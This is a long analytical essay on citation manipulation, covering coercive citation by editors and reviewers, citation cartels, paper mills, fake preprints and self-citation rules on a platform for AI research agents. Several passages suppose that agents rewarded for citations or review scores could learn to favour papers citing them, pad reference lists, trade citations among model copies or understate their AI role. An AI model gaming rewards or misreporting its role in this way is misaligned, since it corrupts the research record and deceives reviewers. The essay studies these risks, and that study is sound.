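The discount can also reduce the effect of reciprocal citation when the agents share an ORCID. In the ASCollab example, two agents each publish 20 papers, and every paper cites all of the other agent's earlier papers. Each agent's papers have between 0 and 19 citations, so each agent has an ordinary h-index of 10. If both agents had the same ORCID, Traxia's weights would reduce the counts to between 0 and 1.9 and the h-index to 1. With different ORCIDs, the h-index would stay at 10.

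Writing 70 papers would be a much smaller obstacle for software than for a human scientist. *Traxia* estimates that an agent can produce a literature synthesis for about $2 to $20, so 70 at that price would cost about $140 to $1,400. The review process may be a greater obstacle, because a human makes the final decision on every paper. If the weight given to self-citations were lowered to 0.05, the agent would need 140 papers, and at 0 it could never reach its target through self-citation. Neither change would affect the unlinked agent, which would still need only 7.

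The specification presents the discount and the ORCID requirement as protection against Sybil networks, in which one operator controls many apparently separate identities. They protect against an operator who registers every agent under one ORCID, but not against one who registers agents under colleagues' names, or against two researchers who agree that their agents will cite each other. The rule proposed by Seeber and colleagues would help if one unlinked agent wrote all seven papers, because its repeated citations would lose value, but not if seven agents wrote one paper each.

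A shared ORCID can also link agents that work independently. A laboratory might register 20 agents under its director, with different models and research topics. Traxia would discount every citation among them, including those that reflect real use of another agent's results. The publication-based definition of self-citation has a similar effect on humans, since Rossi acquires a self-citation because of something Bianchi did.

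Identity could also be based on the underlying model. Traxia records each agent's model and training history and prevents agents with too much shared history from reviewing each other's papers. It does not apply this test to citations, so two copies of the same model under different ORCIDs can cite each other at full weight. Extending the test to citations would prevent this, but it could discount almost every citation in a network like ASCollab, where all the agents share one model.

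Identifying self-citations by human authors is mostly a matter of matching names to people, and Abramo and colleagues used an algorithm that does this with about 97% accuracy. A platform for AI agents could have perfect records and still have to decide whether a copy, a newer version or another agent with the same owner counts as the same author. The effect of any discount on self-citations depends on that decision, because a citation that the platform attributes to a different author keeps its full weight.

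## Citations demanded by editors and reviewers

Outside authors write most of a journal's articles, so an editor who wants more journal self-citations has to get those authors to add them. Authors can hardly refuse when their paper is close to acceptance. *How journals manipulate the importance of research* (Rice, 2012) quotes a letter that an editor of the journal *Leukemia* sent to an author at that stage. "You cite Leukemia once in 42 references," the editor wrote, and asked for more references to the journal's articles. Georg Franck had warned in a 1999 essay that dependence on citation counts could lead to such demands, according to *When journal editors coerce authors to self cite* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2012).

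### What makes a request coercive

The economist Allen Wilhite and the management scholar Eric Fong defined and measured the practice in *Coercive citation in academic publishing* (2012). Their definition, which *Coercive Self-Citation* (2012) quotes, sets three conditions. The editor does not say the manuscript fails to credit earlier work, does not suggest specific articles, authors or a body of work, and directs the author only to the editor's own journal. The letter from *Leukemia* fits this definition because its only criticism concerned the number of references to the journal, and citing any of the journal's articles would have addressed it.

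An author can check whether a fair request has merit. If an editor writes that a paper overlooks a trial with the opposite result, the author can read the trial and judge whether it matters. The request is fair even if the trial appeared in the editor's own journal. However, the definition covers only requests that name no specific works, so an editor can evade it by naming three irrelevant articles.

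Reviewers who demand citations usually name particular papers of their own, so their demands fall outside Wilhite and Fong's definition. The test for reviewers has to be whether the paper under review needs the named works for scholarly reasons. Here, "coercive citation" means any citation that an author adds because an editor or reviewer demanded it without a scholarly reason.

### How often editors demand citations

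Wilhite and Fong emailed their survey to 50,000 people in business and the social sciences, according to their university, UAH. They received 6,672 responses from academics in economics, sociology, psychology and business. The Conversation's *Unethical journals tell academics to pad their papers with citations* reports that 40% of respondents knew of coercive citation and 20% had experienced it. People with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, so the true share could be lower.

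Wilhite and Fong also examined 832 journals in these fields. Respondents named 175 of them as coercers, including one journal named 49 times, though some may have named a journal because of its reputation. Editors mostly targeted junior academics and papers with few authors. Masip (2012) reports in *Coercive citations in academic journals* that 86% of respondents considered coercion inappropriate, yet 57% said they would add superfluous citations before submitting to a journal known for coercion.

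*Authorship and citation manipulation in academic research* (Fong and Wilhite, 2017) extended the survey to 18 disciplines, including medicine, engineering and the natural sciences. More than 110,000 emails drew about 12,000 responses, including some from the earlier survey, and 14.1% of respondents reported coercion. A lower figure than in the earlier survey is to be expected, because most of the added disciplines had below-average rates. The odds of coercion were almost four times the cross-discipline average in marketing and about a fifth of it in mathematics.

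The wider survey confirmed that editors are selective about whom they coerce. An assistant professor's odds of coercion were over 40% higher than a full professor's, and each additional co-author lowered the odds by about 9%. Fong and Wilhite had predicted both results by assuming that editors weigh the benefits of coercion against its drawbacks. Junior academics need publications more and are less likely to complain, and a demand made to a sole author can annoy only one person. The pattern fits this explanation well, although the survey cannot show what editors were thinking.

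Journals with a higher h-index were more likely to appear among the 612 that respondents named, even among the top 30 journals in each discipline. This contradicted another of Fong and Wilhite's predictions, that highly ranked journals would protect their reputations. Editors of good journals may be especially tempted to move up, or years of coerced citations may already have raised the journals' h-indexes. Coercion can also spread within a discipline, because a journal that climbs the ranking pushes others down and pressures their editors to coerce citations too.

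### Adding citations before anyone asks

In the wider survey, more than 40% of respondents agreed that they would probably add unnecessary citations before submitting to a journal with a reputation for requesting them. Over 90% disapproved of coercion, so many people must have held both views. The odds of stronger agreement were about twice as high for assistant professors as for full professors. Agreement was also stronger among respondents who knew of coercion, and stronger still among those who had experienced it. The question was hypothetical, so the answers measure willingness, not how many people have padded a reference list.

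An editor who coerces some authors also influences others, who pad their reference lists without ever receiving a demand. Fong and Wilhite found little systematic evidence in earlier research that padding sways editors, but authors have a reason to pad if they believe it does. Padding is much harder to prove than coercion, because an editor's demand is recorded in a letter. When an author adds five references before submission, only their weak relevance distinguishes them from the rest.

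Fong and Wilhite recommend removing journal self-citations from all impact factors, which would eliminate the editor's gain from either practice. The change would not affect reviewers, who want citations to their own work from any journal.

### Reviewers who ask for citations to themselves

An article published in 2024 stated that it included 13 references because reviewers had strongly requested them, "although they are completely irrelevant to the present work". Barnett's *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?* opens with this rare public example. It also cites a survey in which 23% of authors reported that a reviewer had required unnecessary references to the reviewer's own publications.

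Elsevier can compare its reviewers' records with the papers they reviewed, and it looked for reviewers who demanded citations to their own work. In *Citation manipulation*, Fennell and Baas (2019) studied 69,096 reviewers with at least five reviews and five publications. Of these, 54,821 had been cited in at least one paper they reviewed. Reviewed papers typically supplied only about 1% of a reviewer's citations. They identified more than 1,000 reviewers with unusual patterns and checked whether authors had added the citations during review.

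Fennell and Baas classified 98.5% of reviewers as innocent, because authors had added less than 10% of the citations to the reviewer's work during review. Another 1.4% were moderately suspicious, with 10% to 90% added, and 0.1% were highly suspicious, with more than 90% added. If these percentages refer to all 54,821 reviewers, the two suspicious groups contain about 770 and 55 people. Fennell and Baas conceded that the cutoffs were arbitrary. In a later paper, they counted close to 500 reviewers whose work was consistently cited in the papers they reviewed, according to Editage's *Elsevier probes its peer reviewers for potential citation manipulation*.

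A few reviewers can still collect many citations. One scientist with an h-index of 90 had reviewed 152 papers, and 146 of them cited the scientist's work, with 1,427 references in total, or more than nine per paper. These made up only 14% of the scientist's citations in the data, well below the 38% at which a standard statistical rule would have marked an outlier. A test based on percentages can therefore miss a highly cited reviewer who demands many citations.

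Barnett tested whether being cited in an article changes a reviewer's verdict on it, using 37,332 reviews from four journals that publish every review and every version of an article. He compared reviewers of the same version of an article, so differences in quality between articles could not explain the results. Authors did not know their reviewers when they wrote the first version, and reviewers whose work it cited were no more likely to approve it than the others. From the second version on, authors knew the reviewers' names, and the estimated probability of approval was 60% for cited reviewers and 48% for the others.

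Barnett also examined 441 reviews in which reviewers mentioned their own work after the first version of an article had not cited it. Reviewers approved 92% of second versions that cited them and 76% of those that did not. This comparison was not between reviewers of the same article, and authors who added the citation may also have revised more thoroughly. Many of the requests may have been fair. Reviewers who suggested other people's work were also less likely to approve, which suggests that reviewers often mention missing literature because they are dissatisfied with a paper.

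Reviewers may respond to citations they never requested. In *Cite-seeing and reviewing*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,314 papers and 1,717 reviewers at two conferences and estimated that citing a reviewer raises that reviewer's score by 0.23 points on a five-point scale. A full point from one reviewer moved a paper up by 11% of the ranking on average, so 0.23 points would move it up by about 2.5%. Barnett found no such benefit in first versions, so the effect may depend on the venue. Where it exists, authors can gain by citing likely reviewers.

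### Agents that review one another

Coercion works because the person who controls acceptance also benefits from the citations. An agent could be in this position in any network where agents both publish and review. The agents in ASCollab do both, but they are not rewarded for citations, so they have no evident reason to favour papers that cite them.

If developers did reward agents for citations, favouritism could develop even if no agent demanded citations or had a concept of coercion. Suppose a network counts only the references in accepted papers. A reviewer that gives a high score to a paper citing its own work would then be more likely to receive those citations, and reinforcement learning would strengthen the scoring habits that led to the reward. Authors rewarded for acceptance could in turn learn that citing reviewers' work helps their papers get accepted.

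Hiding the author's identity from the reviewer, as ASCollab does, prevents some of this. A reviewer that does not know who wrote a paper cannot return a favour to an agent that cited it elsewhere. The author's reputation also cannot affect the score, although the evidence that it affects AI reviewers is mixed. *When AI reviews science* (2026) found that telling an AI reviewer that a paper came from a world-leading laboratory raised the paper's score by an average of 0.25 points, but *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that author identity had minimal effect.

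But the reviewer can still find its own papers in the reference list, which is all it needs to favour papers that cite it. Removing the author's name also leaves the writing style intact. According to research summarised in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026), language models tend to prefer their own output when they act as judges. A reviewer could therefore favour a copy of itself without recognising it.

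Hiding the reviewer's identity makes it harder for an author to target citations at the reviewer. In a network of 16 agents, however, an author could cite one paper by each of the other 15 and be sure of citing its reviewers. Anonymity also fails if a reviewer asks the author to cite several papers by the same agent, since the author can guess that this agent is the reviewer.

Barnett proposes a stricter arrangement in which human reviewers give a first recommendation before they see any references. A platform could easily do the same for a software reviewer by removing the reference list and the names in the text. The software could not check the paper's sources in that first review, so it would need to review the paper again with the references restored. A large change in the score would show the platform how much the references had mattered.

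AI reviewers can already demand citations. *Evaluating the potential risks of employing large language models in peer review* reports that Claude 2.0, an older language model, produced plausible citation requests for cancer biology manuscripts, including requests for unrelated references. People can use such a model to promote their own work. Barnett found a review that a human reviewer had probably written with AI and that contained six unexplained citations to the reviewer's own articles. There appears to be no reported case of an AI agent demanding citations to raise its own citation count.

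AI reviewers can affect citation counts even if they have nothing to gain. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, provided an AI-generated review for each of 22,977 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) found 1,356 citations in a sample of 100 of these reviews. If the sample is typical, the system produced about 310,000 citations for a single conference. Many of them probably supported a point without asking the author to add a reference. Still, a slight preference for certain works would appear in thousands of reviews at once, whereas a coercive human reviewer can influence only the papers that editors send them.

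AI agents that write papers may also be easier to coerce than human authors. An assistant professor complies out of fear for their career but can complain to colleagues or choose another journal. An agent has no career to protect, but it may add every reference reviewers request if it was instructed or trained to satisfy them. However, a platform can store all reviews and automatically flag any request to cite the reviewer's own work. Fong and Wilhite already consider coercion relatively easy to document among humans, because editors put their requests in writing.

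### Writing for an automated reviewer

An agent can also adapt to a reviewer in advance, as authors do when they pad a reference list. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that automate research, describes two arrangements that encourage this. The AI Scientist, a system that writes complete papers, runs an automated reviewer on its own papers to decide which results to keep. CycleResearcher uses a reviewer model's scores as a training reward. In both cases, features the reviewer favours make a paper more likely to succeed, whether or not they improve the research.

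Superficial changes to a paper can raise its review score. In *Review Arcade* (2026), automated rewriting raised the overall score for 36% of papers, though one of the editing prompts had no significant effect. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) tested AI rewrites of 60 papers submitted to ICLR, a major AI conference, and found that scores rose more often than they fell with each of the three reviewer models. The rewritten papers also became more alike in style.

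An AI reviewer may notice a fault but barely penalise it. *PaperAnchor* (2026) tested AI reviewers on papers in which five numbers in the text contradicted the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the scores hardly fell. If AI reviewers treat irrelevant references the same way, training an agent on their scores would do little to discourage it from adding such references, even if the reviewers criticised them in writing.

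No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether adding references raises an AI reviewer's score. Leysen and colleagues' review of the cues known to influence AI reviewers includes hidden instructions, prestigious affiliations and AI-written text, but not reference lists.

Research on settings other than peer review shows that citations can affect language models regardless of what the citations contain. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models true and false claims with real citations, fabricated citations or none. Both kinds of citation made the models hallucinate (produce false or unsupported output) more often, while the prestige of the cited venue had a negligible effect. The increase was largest when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim, so the models were not just trusting any claim that had a reference. The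 implications for review scores are unclear.

Jev, one of the six AI reviewers that Leysen and colleagues tested, could not respond to a padded reference list because it receives a paper's text, including in-text citations, only up to the references. The other five were language models, which received the whole paper as a PDF.

Leysen and colleagues changed only the statement about AI use in 150 papers and compared the ratings. All six reviewers gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work, so an agent trained on such ratings might learn to understate its own role. Researchers could easily adapt this experiment to reference lists by testing 150 papers with their original references, with ten relevant additions and with ten irrelevant ones. The original reviews cost an average of 5.8 cents each, so reviewing each version twice would take 900 reviews and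 cost about $52. Human authors have to guess what an editor will reward, but a research agent with access to its reviewer could run the same test on its own drafts.

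## Groups of authors and journals that trade citations

Members of a citation cartel cite each other to raise their own citation measures. The members can be authors, journals or research agents. When two authors trade citations, discounting self-citations does not remove the traded ones, and neither author needs power over the other's publications.

Citation stacking is a large flow of excess citations from one journal, the donor, to another, the recipient, that raises the recipient's impact factor. Times Higher Education's *Citing to win as journals 'game' system* quotes Marie McVeigh, then director of the Journal Citation Reports, on the "inordinate, sometimes exclusive concentration" of citations in the years that count toward the impact factor. A cartel of journals normally produces stacking, but stacking can also occur without one, for instance if an author fills a review with references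 to a journal without its editors' knowledge.

### Small fields

A small field can look like a cartel in citation data. If only a dozen people study a family of deep-sea worms, they will cite one another constantly because there is nobody else to cite. Chakraborty, Pradhan and colleagues (2018), in *On Good and Bad Intentions behind Anomalous Citation Patterns among Journals*, list other harmless causes, such as journals that specialise in reviews. In their data, one acoustics journal supplied 86% of the citations it received, which they associate with its specialised subject.

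Iztok Fister Jr., who helped develop an algorithm for finding cartels, told the blog Retraction Watch that a cartel usually shows at least one of three signs: it involves only two or three journals, it has fewer authors than a healthy field would, or its journals share many editors. The worm specialists could easily show all three, and Fister said that experts still have to read the papers before they accuse anyone. Those experts can ask whether removing the references would leave a gap in the paper, as it would in a paper about worms but not in one whose authors added them as a favour.

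### Whether a cartel needs intent

*Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences* (Agricola, Heller and colleagues, 2025), a report for two international mathematical organisations, defines a cartel as people who agree to cite one another whether or not the work is relevant. Thomson Reuters, which published the impact factor before Clarivate, suspended journals for their citation patterns alone. It avoided the word "cartel" because the word implies a deliberate attempt to game the system, as The Scholarly Kitchen (2016) explains.

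One such suspension involved two journals from the same publisher. In 2015, *Applied Clinical Informatics* supplied 39% of the citations to *Methods of Information in Medicine*, and 86% of these were to papers from the two years that count toward the impact factor. Editors of the journals had written studies of the journals' recent articles and put every article they studied in the reference list. The publisher called the effect unintentional and offered to leave the studies out of the calculation, but Thomson Reuters suspended *Applied Clinical Informatics* anyway. Phil Davis, the consultant who analysed the case, said he could not dispute the editors' stated intentions but pointed out that they could have listed the articles in an appendix.

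Intent matters much more for punishing people than for correcting a ranking. An accusation of collusion can end a career, but the citations distort the ranking equally whatever the editors intended. Requiring proof of an agreement would also protect most cartels, because their members have good reason not to write one down.

Training could also lead agents to trade citations without agreeing to do so. A more practical test is whether the trading would continue if citations were no longer rewarded. The worm specialists would still cite one another, but the members of a cartel would have no reason to. Nobody can run this experiment on a scientific field, but a developer could rerun a network of agents without citation counts and rewards.

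### Journals that traded citations

The impact factor of the medical journal *Cell Transplantation* rose from 3.482 in 2006 to 6.204 in 2010. In The Scholarly Kitchen (2012), Davis traced much of the 2010 figure to two review articles in other journals. The first, in *Medical Science Monitor*, had 490 references, 445 of them to *Cell Transplantation* papers from 2008 and 2009, the two years that counted toward the 2010 impact factor. Three of the review's four authors were on the editorial board of *Cell Transplantation*. Two of these editors also wrote the second review, in *The Scientific World Journal*, which gave *Cell Transplantation* another 96 citations.

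Without these 541 citations, the impact factor would have been 4.082, so the two reviews raised it by 52%. *Medical Science Monitor* charged $1,100 to publish an article, or about $2.50 for each of the 445 citations.

Thomson Reuters withheld the 2011 impact factors of all three journals. Hindawi, which had taken over *The Scientific World Journal*, retracted two articles and sanctioned their authors and the editor who had accepted them, according to Retraction Watch (2012). But Hindawi's Paul Peters rejected the word "cartel", because *Cell Transplantation* had never published excessive citations to *The Scientific World Journal* in return. A reader replied that *The Scientific World Journal* had received its share of citations in the review itself. Of the 28 references that did not go to *Cell Transplantation*, 26 went to recent papers in *The Scientific World Journal*. If those citations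 were the return favour, the journal received them immediately and did not have to rely on another journal to cite it later.

A group of Brazilian editors did rely on one another to return citations later. From 2009, they published articles with hundreds of references to one another's journals. Retraction Watch reports that none of the articles cited the journal it appeared in, so checks for excessive self-citation missed the scheme. In 2011 alone, four journals published seven such reviews, according to a comment on The Scholarly Kitchen by the *Nature* reporter who covered the case: *Clinics*, *Jornal Brasileiro de Pneumologia*, *Revista da Associação Médica Brasileira* and *Acta Ortopédica Brasileira*. All four gave and received citations, and the reviews raised the impact factor of each.

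Thomson Reuters discovered the exchange in 2013 using a new program that searched for concentrated bursts of citations from one journal to another. It suspended the impact factors of 14 journals for a year, including these four. Mauricio Rocha-e-Silva lost his post as editor of *Clinics*, which also retracted reviews from the scheme, while the other three editors kept theirs. The case is unusually clear because Rocha-e-Silva admitted both the exchange and its aim, which was to raise the impact factors. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Punishment for citation stacking*, he also criticised Capes, the agency that evaluates Brazilian graduate programmes, for giving the impact factor too much weight.

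Fister considered cartels statistically negligible across science. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that 20 journals lost their impact factors in 2025 for excessive self-citation or stacking. Neither the estimate nor the count includes undetected schemes, and Rocha-e-Silva said that a few other journals had taken part in his scheme and escaped.

### Highly cited mathematicians

Clarivate publishes an annual list of highly cited researchers, based on papers in the top 1% by citations for their field and year. In 2023 it left out mathematics, acknowledging that low citation rates made the field vulnerable to manipulation. *Detection of the papermilling behavior* (Podlubny, 2024) gives the thresholds for a highly cited mathematics paper: 3 citations for a paper from 2025, 9 for one from 2024 and 56 for one from 2020. Self-citations count, so co-authors could lift a new paper into the top 1%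 by writing three more that cite it.

Domingo Docampo of the University of Vigo called such groups "citation rings" in a 2024 essay excerpted by beSpacific. He has also tracked which universities produce the most highly cited mathematics papers. In 2000–2004, Stanford had 42 papers in the top 1% and China Medical University in Taiwan had none. For 2020–2024, *The Signal and the Noise* (Docampo, 2026) gives 35 for Stanford and 124 for China Medical University, which has no mathematics programme, according to Agricola and colleagues.

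Docampo also divides an author's citations by the number of papers that cite the author. For 80% of mathematicians with more than 20 papers, this ratio is between 1.1 and 1.6. One mathematician had 12,064 citations from 3,619 papers, or 3.33 per paper. A review of membranes for absorbing carbon dioxide cited this mathematician 35 times and another 20 times, although the highly cited papers of both are in functional analysis, a branch of pure mathematics.

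It is hard to imagine a scholarly reason for those 55 references, but we cannot tell from them whether the review's authors traded the citations, sold them or did someone a favour. If the citations went only one way, a search for mutual citations would miss them. *The Citation Payola* (2025), published by For Better Science, suggests that participants in one-way schemes consider them less conspicuous than mutual ones.

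In another comparison, Docampo weighted citations by the standing of the journals and institutions they came from. He ranked 150 winners of major prizes and grants together with 150 researchers who each had more than ten highly cited papers. The prize and grant winners took 88 of the top 100 places, and the highly cited researchers took 95 of the bottom 100. Prizewinners tend to work at prestigious institutions, so the weighting would probably favour them even if nobody had cheated. *Screening articles by citation reputation* (2025) also warns that its related method can underrate work that is influential mainly outside mathematics.

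Universities had a strong reason to welcome such researchers, because the Shanghai ranking of world universities counts those on Clarivate's list. In 2019, 11 of the 89 highly cited mathematicians gave China Medical University as their main affiliation. The university ranked in the top 300 in 2022 but only in the top 500 in 2024. Agricola and colleagues assume that the removal of mathematics from Clarivate's list contributed to the fall.

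### A ring reported in 2026

In 2026 Retraction Watch reported on a network around Thippa Reddy Gadekallu, a computer scientist at Zhejiang A&F University in China. In ten years he had published more than 440 articles with over 1,000 co-authors, and by 2025 the articles had been cited more than 23,000 times. *Uncovering a “citation ring”* (Fisch, 2026) describes how María de los Ángeles Oviedo García, an economist at the University of Seville, examined information that publishers release about who edited his articles. She concluded that Gadekallu and his co-authors passed review assignments to one another and then insisted that the authors they reviewed cite the group's work.

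On this account, the donors were mostly outsiders who wanted their papers accepted, and the members exchanged opportunities to demand citations. Gadekallu categorically denies any coordination, pressure or exchange. Oviedo García called on the journals to investigate, and Fisch reports no sanctions. The citation total alone would not prove that citations were arranged, since a scientist with 1,000 co-authors can expect many citations from them anyway.

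COPE, an organisation that advises editors on publication ethics, describes another case involving control over what gets published. Researchers at three universities appeared to be using special issues of several journals to cite one another. In many of the articles, a very high share of the references, and in some cases all of them, were to the group's own work.

### Syndicates, sycophants and beneficiaries

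Spanakis, Alexandrou and Spinellis (2026), in *Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals*, looked for dense citation groups without accusing anyone of misconduct. They used Crossref's records for 2020–2024 and ranked the journals in each of five subject areas by a measure that gives more weight to citations from influential journals. "Case" authors had at least three papers, with at least 70% of them in the bottom quarter of journals, and "control" authors met the same conditions for the top quarter. The researchers matched each case author with a control author in the same subject area who had a similar h-index for the period, which gave 9,431 pairs.

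On average, case authors gave 0.40% of their citations of other people to former co-authors, compared with 0.06% for control authors. Of the people case authors cited, 0.42% cited them back, compared with 0.09% for control authors. The rates for case authors were 6.7 and 4.7 times as high, but they are so small that they don't suggest that a typical author in a low-impact journal belongs to a cartel.

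Spanakis and colleagues then flagged 277 authors who had unusual citation patterns overall and also concentrated their citations within a tight circle. Of these, 93.5% were case authors. This percentage does not measure how many of the 277 manipulated citations, and it was likely to be high because the score gave the most weight to the features that best separated case authors from control authors. The paper also reports that the general test for unusual patterns flagged only 269 authors by itself, so 277 could not have passed both tests unless the settings differed.

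Spanakis and colleagues call a connected group of flagged authors a "syndicate". "Sycophants" give more citations within the syndicate than they receive, and "beneficiaries" receive these citations. In the largest syndicate, which has 23 members, citations flow from the edges toward one central author, with bursts in 2021 and 2024. Spanakis and colleagues state that the labels describe positions in a network and do not imply intent or misconduct, but also interpret the flow as "coordinated".

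Former students who cite their supervisor's work could produce the same pattern. The ten highest-scoring authors had only 4 to 14 papers each, several of them in regional journals on subjects such as soil science and veterinary medicine, so some may simply work in small fields. The analysis did not examine whether any citation was relevant, so it could flag innocent groups. It also covered only about a tenth of authors. A ring of 20 people would have about two members in the sample on average, so the analysis could miss real cartels.

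### Strategic and sincere scholars

Phelps, in *How citation cartels give ‘strategic scholars’ an advantage*, uses simple arithmetic to explain why trading citations pays. He imagines 20 scholars who work on the same topic. Ten are "strategic" and cite only one another, while ten are "sincere" and spread their citations evenly over everyone. Each scholar writes ten papers a year with ten citations in each, so each group gives 1,000 citations a year:

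*strategic group receives 1,000 from its own members + 500 from sincere scholars = 1,500*

*sincere group receives 500 from its own members + 0 from strategic scholars = 500*

After ten years the totals are 15,000 and 5,000. The gap grows every year, but the ratio remains 3 to 1.

Phelps assumes that everyone's papers are equally worth citing. If the sincere scholars considered the strategic group's papers worthless and ignored them, each group would receive 1,000 citations a year, so even a cartel that produced nothing of value would receive as many citations as the sincere scholars.

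If only two of the 20 scholars are strategic, each of them receives 190 citations a year and each sincere scholar receives 90. If ten are strategic, the figures are 150 and 50. If all 20 are, everyone receives 100, the same as if nobody had traded citations. A scholar always gains citations by joining an existing cartel, but each member's benefit shrinks as the cartel grows.

The model leaves out detection and keeps the groups fixed. Podlubny describes a snowball effect in which people join a group to gain publications and then cite its members in their later papers. A similar process could occur among agents without recruitment if developers repeatedly kept the most cited agents and replaced the rest. This would select the strategic agents, even if no agent had planned to trade citations.

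### What a cartel needs

Davis worried that the *Cell Transplantation* scheme took little effort, brought large rewards and was hard to detect, and that shared editorial boards made it easy to arrange. In general, an exchange lasts only if the partners deal with each other repeatedly, can recognise one another, both gain and face little risk. Whether AI agents meet these conditions depends partly on whether they are copies of one model or belong to different owners.

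Repeated contact matters because whoever cites first has to trust the other to return the favour. ASCollab's agents publish in the same archive round after round, so they have many chances to return a citation. On an open platform, agents with different owners might meet only once, although a public record of citations would let an agent find others that usually reciprocate. Copies of one model may need no contact to trade citations, because training gives them all the same habits. They may also choose similar references without trading citations at all.

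Editors recognise their partners by name, and agents can do the same wherever references include an identifier, as they do in ASCollab. A platform could hide the identifiers while an agent writes, making it harder for agents with different owners to find their partners. Hiding them would be less effective against copies, which might still favour one another's papers for their style.

Whether an agent gains by citing another depends on how developers assign rewards. Suppose one agent cites another ten times. If both are copies of a model that the developer trains on the combined citations of all its copies, the ten citations raise their shared reward even if the second agent never cites the first. If each agent has a separate reward, as agents with different owners normally would, the first gains only if the second cites it in return.

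Agents also face different risks. Rocha-e-Silva lost his editorship, and Hindawi's policy was to ban authors from its journals for three years. If an agent is banned, its owner may be able to replace it with a new one under another name. However, a platform can record every citation and every message between agents, whereas editors can make arrangements in person. If a developer finds that copies of its model are trading citations, it can retrain the model and correct all of them at once. No single developer can do that for agents with different owners, and each owner benefits from the citations their own agent receives.

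## Papers produced in order to cite

A manipulator who controls the citing document doesn't have to persuade anyone, whereas cartel members depend on one another for citations and a coercive reviewer depends on authors giving in. Such a manipulator can pay a business to put references in papers it is producing anyway, post a fake paper where Google Scholar will find it, or add references to the data that a publisher sends to databases.

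### Citations for sale

A paper mill is a business that produces papers and sells authorship or citations in them. It writes a manuscript, often with fabricated data, and gets a journal to accept it. It can also add references to other customers' papers or to papers it sold earlier. Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist who studies fake papers, confirmed in an article reposted by NYU that mills can do this.

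*Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (2026) estimates that more than 400,000 suspected mill papers have appeared in the past 20 years, and that the mills earn tens of millions of dollars a year. The mills' output doubles every 18 months, while the total number of papers doubles every 15 years, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Sophisticated global networks’ undermining science, finds study* (2025).

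Ibrahim and colleagues bought the 50 citations for their fictional author from a seller they found through an account on ResearchGate, a networking site for scientists. The account hosted many papers citing an author they considered suspicious. The seller's website advertised an "H-index & Citations Booster". The seller charged $300 for 50 citations or $500 for 100, and listed 22 journals where the citing papers might appear, 14 of them in Scopus.

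The team paid $300 and named ten papers for the seller to cite. Four citing papers appeared within 33 days and a fifth after 40 days. The first four were in the same special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry, although they discussed the politics of fake news. In two of the five papers, the text mentioned none of the works in the reference list. In the other three, the text left out 69% to 90% of them.

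All five papers that cited the fictional author also cited the same 18 works by another scientist. When the team examined everything the journal had published in the first half of 2023, they found 11 authors who had received at least ten citations from each of several papers. The seller was probably using each paper to fill several orders, which spreads the cost of producing it.

### Highly cited cancer papers with few readers

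Adrian Barnett, the statistician who studied how reviewers respond to being cited, also led a study of paper mills in cancer research. He and his colleagues trained a language model called BERT to recognise titles and abstracts similar to those of retracted mill papers, then ran it on 33,159 papers that 20 high-impact journals published from 2012 to 2023. It flagged 4,085 papers, or 12.3%, according to Xu Yue (2026) in a *China Science Daily* report on the study's first version. *Nature Cancer* was the only one of the 20 journals with no flagged papers.

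The final version appeared in October 2026. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) reports that flagged papers had 50% to 100% more citations than the others within one to three years of publication, yet fewer people read them or opened them online. Flagged papers also mostly cited, and were mostly cited by, other flagged papers. Barnett interprets this to mean that customers who buy a paper get citations to it as part of the deal.

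The study estimates that flagged papers may also have raised the two-year citation rate of the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research* by 10% to 21% each year. This rate is similar to an impact factor. The journal's publisher told Xu that it was reviewing the findings and declined to comment on whether its impact factors were inflated.

Adam Day, who founded the research data company Clear Skies, objects that BERT also flags genuine papers. Barnett's university reports that BERT correctly identified suspicious papers 91% of the time in tests on verified examples (QUT, 2026), but this figure does not show how often it flags genuine ones. If it wrongly flagged 5% of genuine papers, and the journals contained about 2,820 mill papers, it would produce 4,085 flags, of which about 1,500 would be wrong.

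Barnett replies that some false positives would not change the overall trend in such a large sample. That is true if the wrongly flagged papers have ordinary citation counts, because they would then shrink the measured difference. But a large sample does not help if the errors are concentrated in certain topics. Papers in a fast-growing area may have similar abstracts, collect many citations and cite one another heavily without a mill being involved. The low readership is harder to explain this way, since a popular topic should attract readers too, so it is the strongest sign that many of the citations came from people who had not read the papers.

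Other research suggests that some of these citations point to unreliable work. *Verification of nucleotide sequence reagent identities in original publications* identified 91 papers in *Molecular Cancer*, another journal with many flagged papers, that misidentified short DNA or RNA sequences used in the experiments. Other works had cited these papers 7,932 times. Honest scientists can make such mistakes, so the errors don't prove that mills wrote the papers.

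### Fake preprints

A preprint is a paper that its authors post online before peer review. To plant citations with one, a manipulator writes or copies a text, invents authors for it, adds the references and uploads it to a preprint server. *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics* (2012) points out that any document in Google Scholar's index can give citations, so the preprint's references count once it is indexed.

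Producing papers in order to cite other papers does not require a language model. In 2010 Labbé raised the h-index of an imaginary scientist, Ike Antkare, by posting meaningless texts that all contained the same references. Anyone who opened one of the texts would have noticed at once that something was wrong.

Ibrahim and colleagues tried the same idea with ChatGPT, which wrote 20 papers about fake news under the name of one invented author. The papers cited only that author. arXiv's requirements for new accounts kept the team out, but three other servers accepted the papers. Google Scholar then credited the author with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, and even counted citations to papers that did not exist. One server, Authorea, deleted the papers two weeks later, but the citations from them remained in Google Scholar. A manipulator could therefore destroy the evidence by deleting the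 citing papers once Google Scholar has counted them, and still keep the citations.

A case from 2026 shows the same method outside an experiment. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes how Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, checked who had recently cited her. One citing paper was a reworded copy of a preprint she had written with Grischa Liebel and Sebastian Baltes. The copy's six listed authors did not exist, though three supposedly worked at the same universities as the real authors. The copy also cited many works unrelated to its subject.

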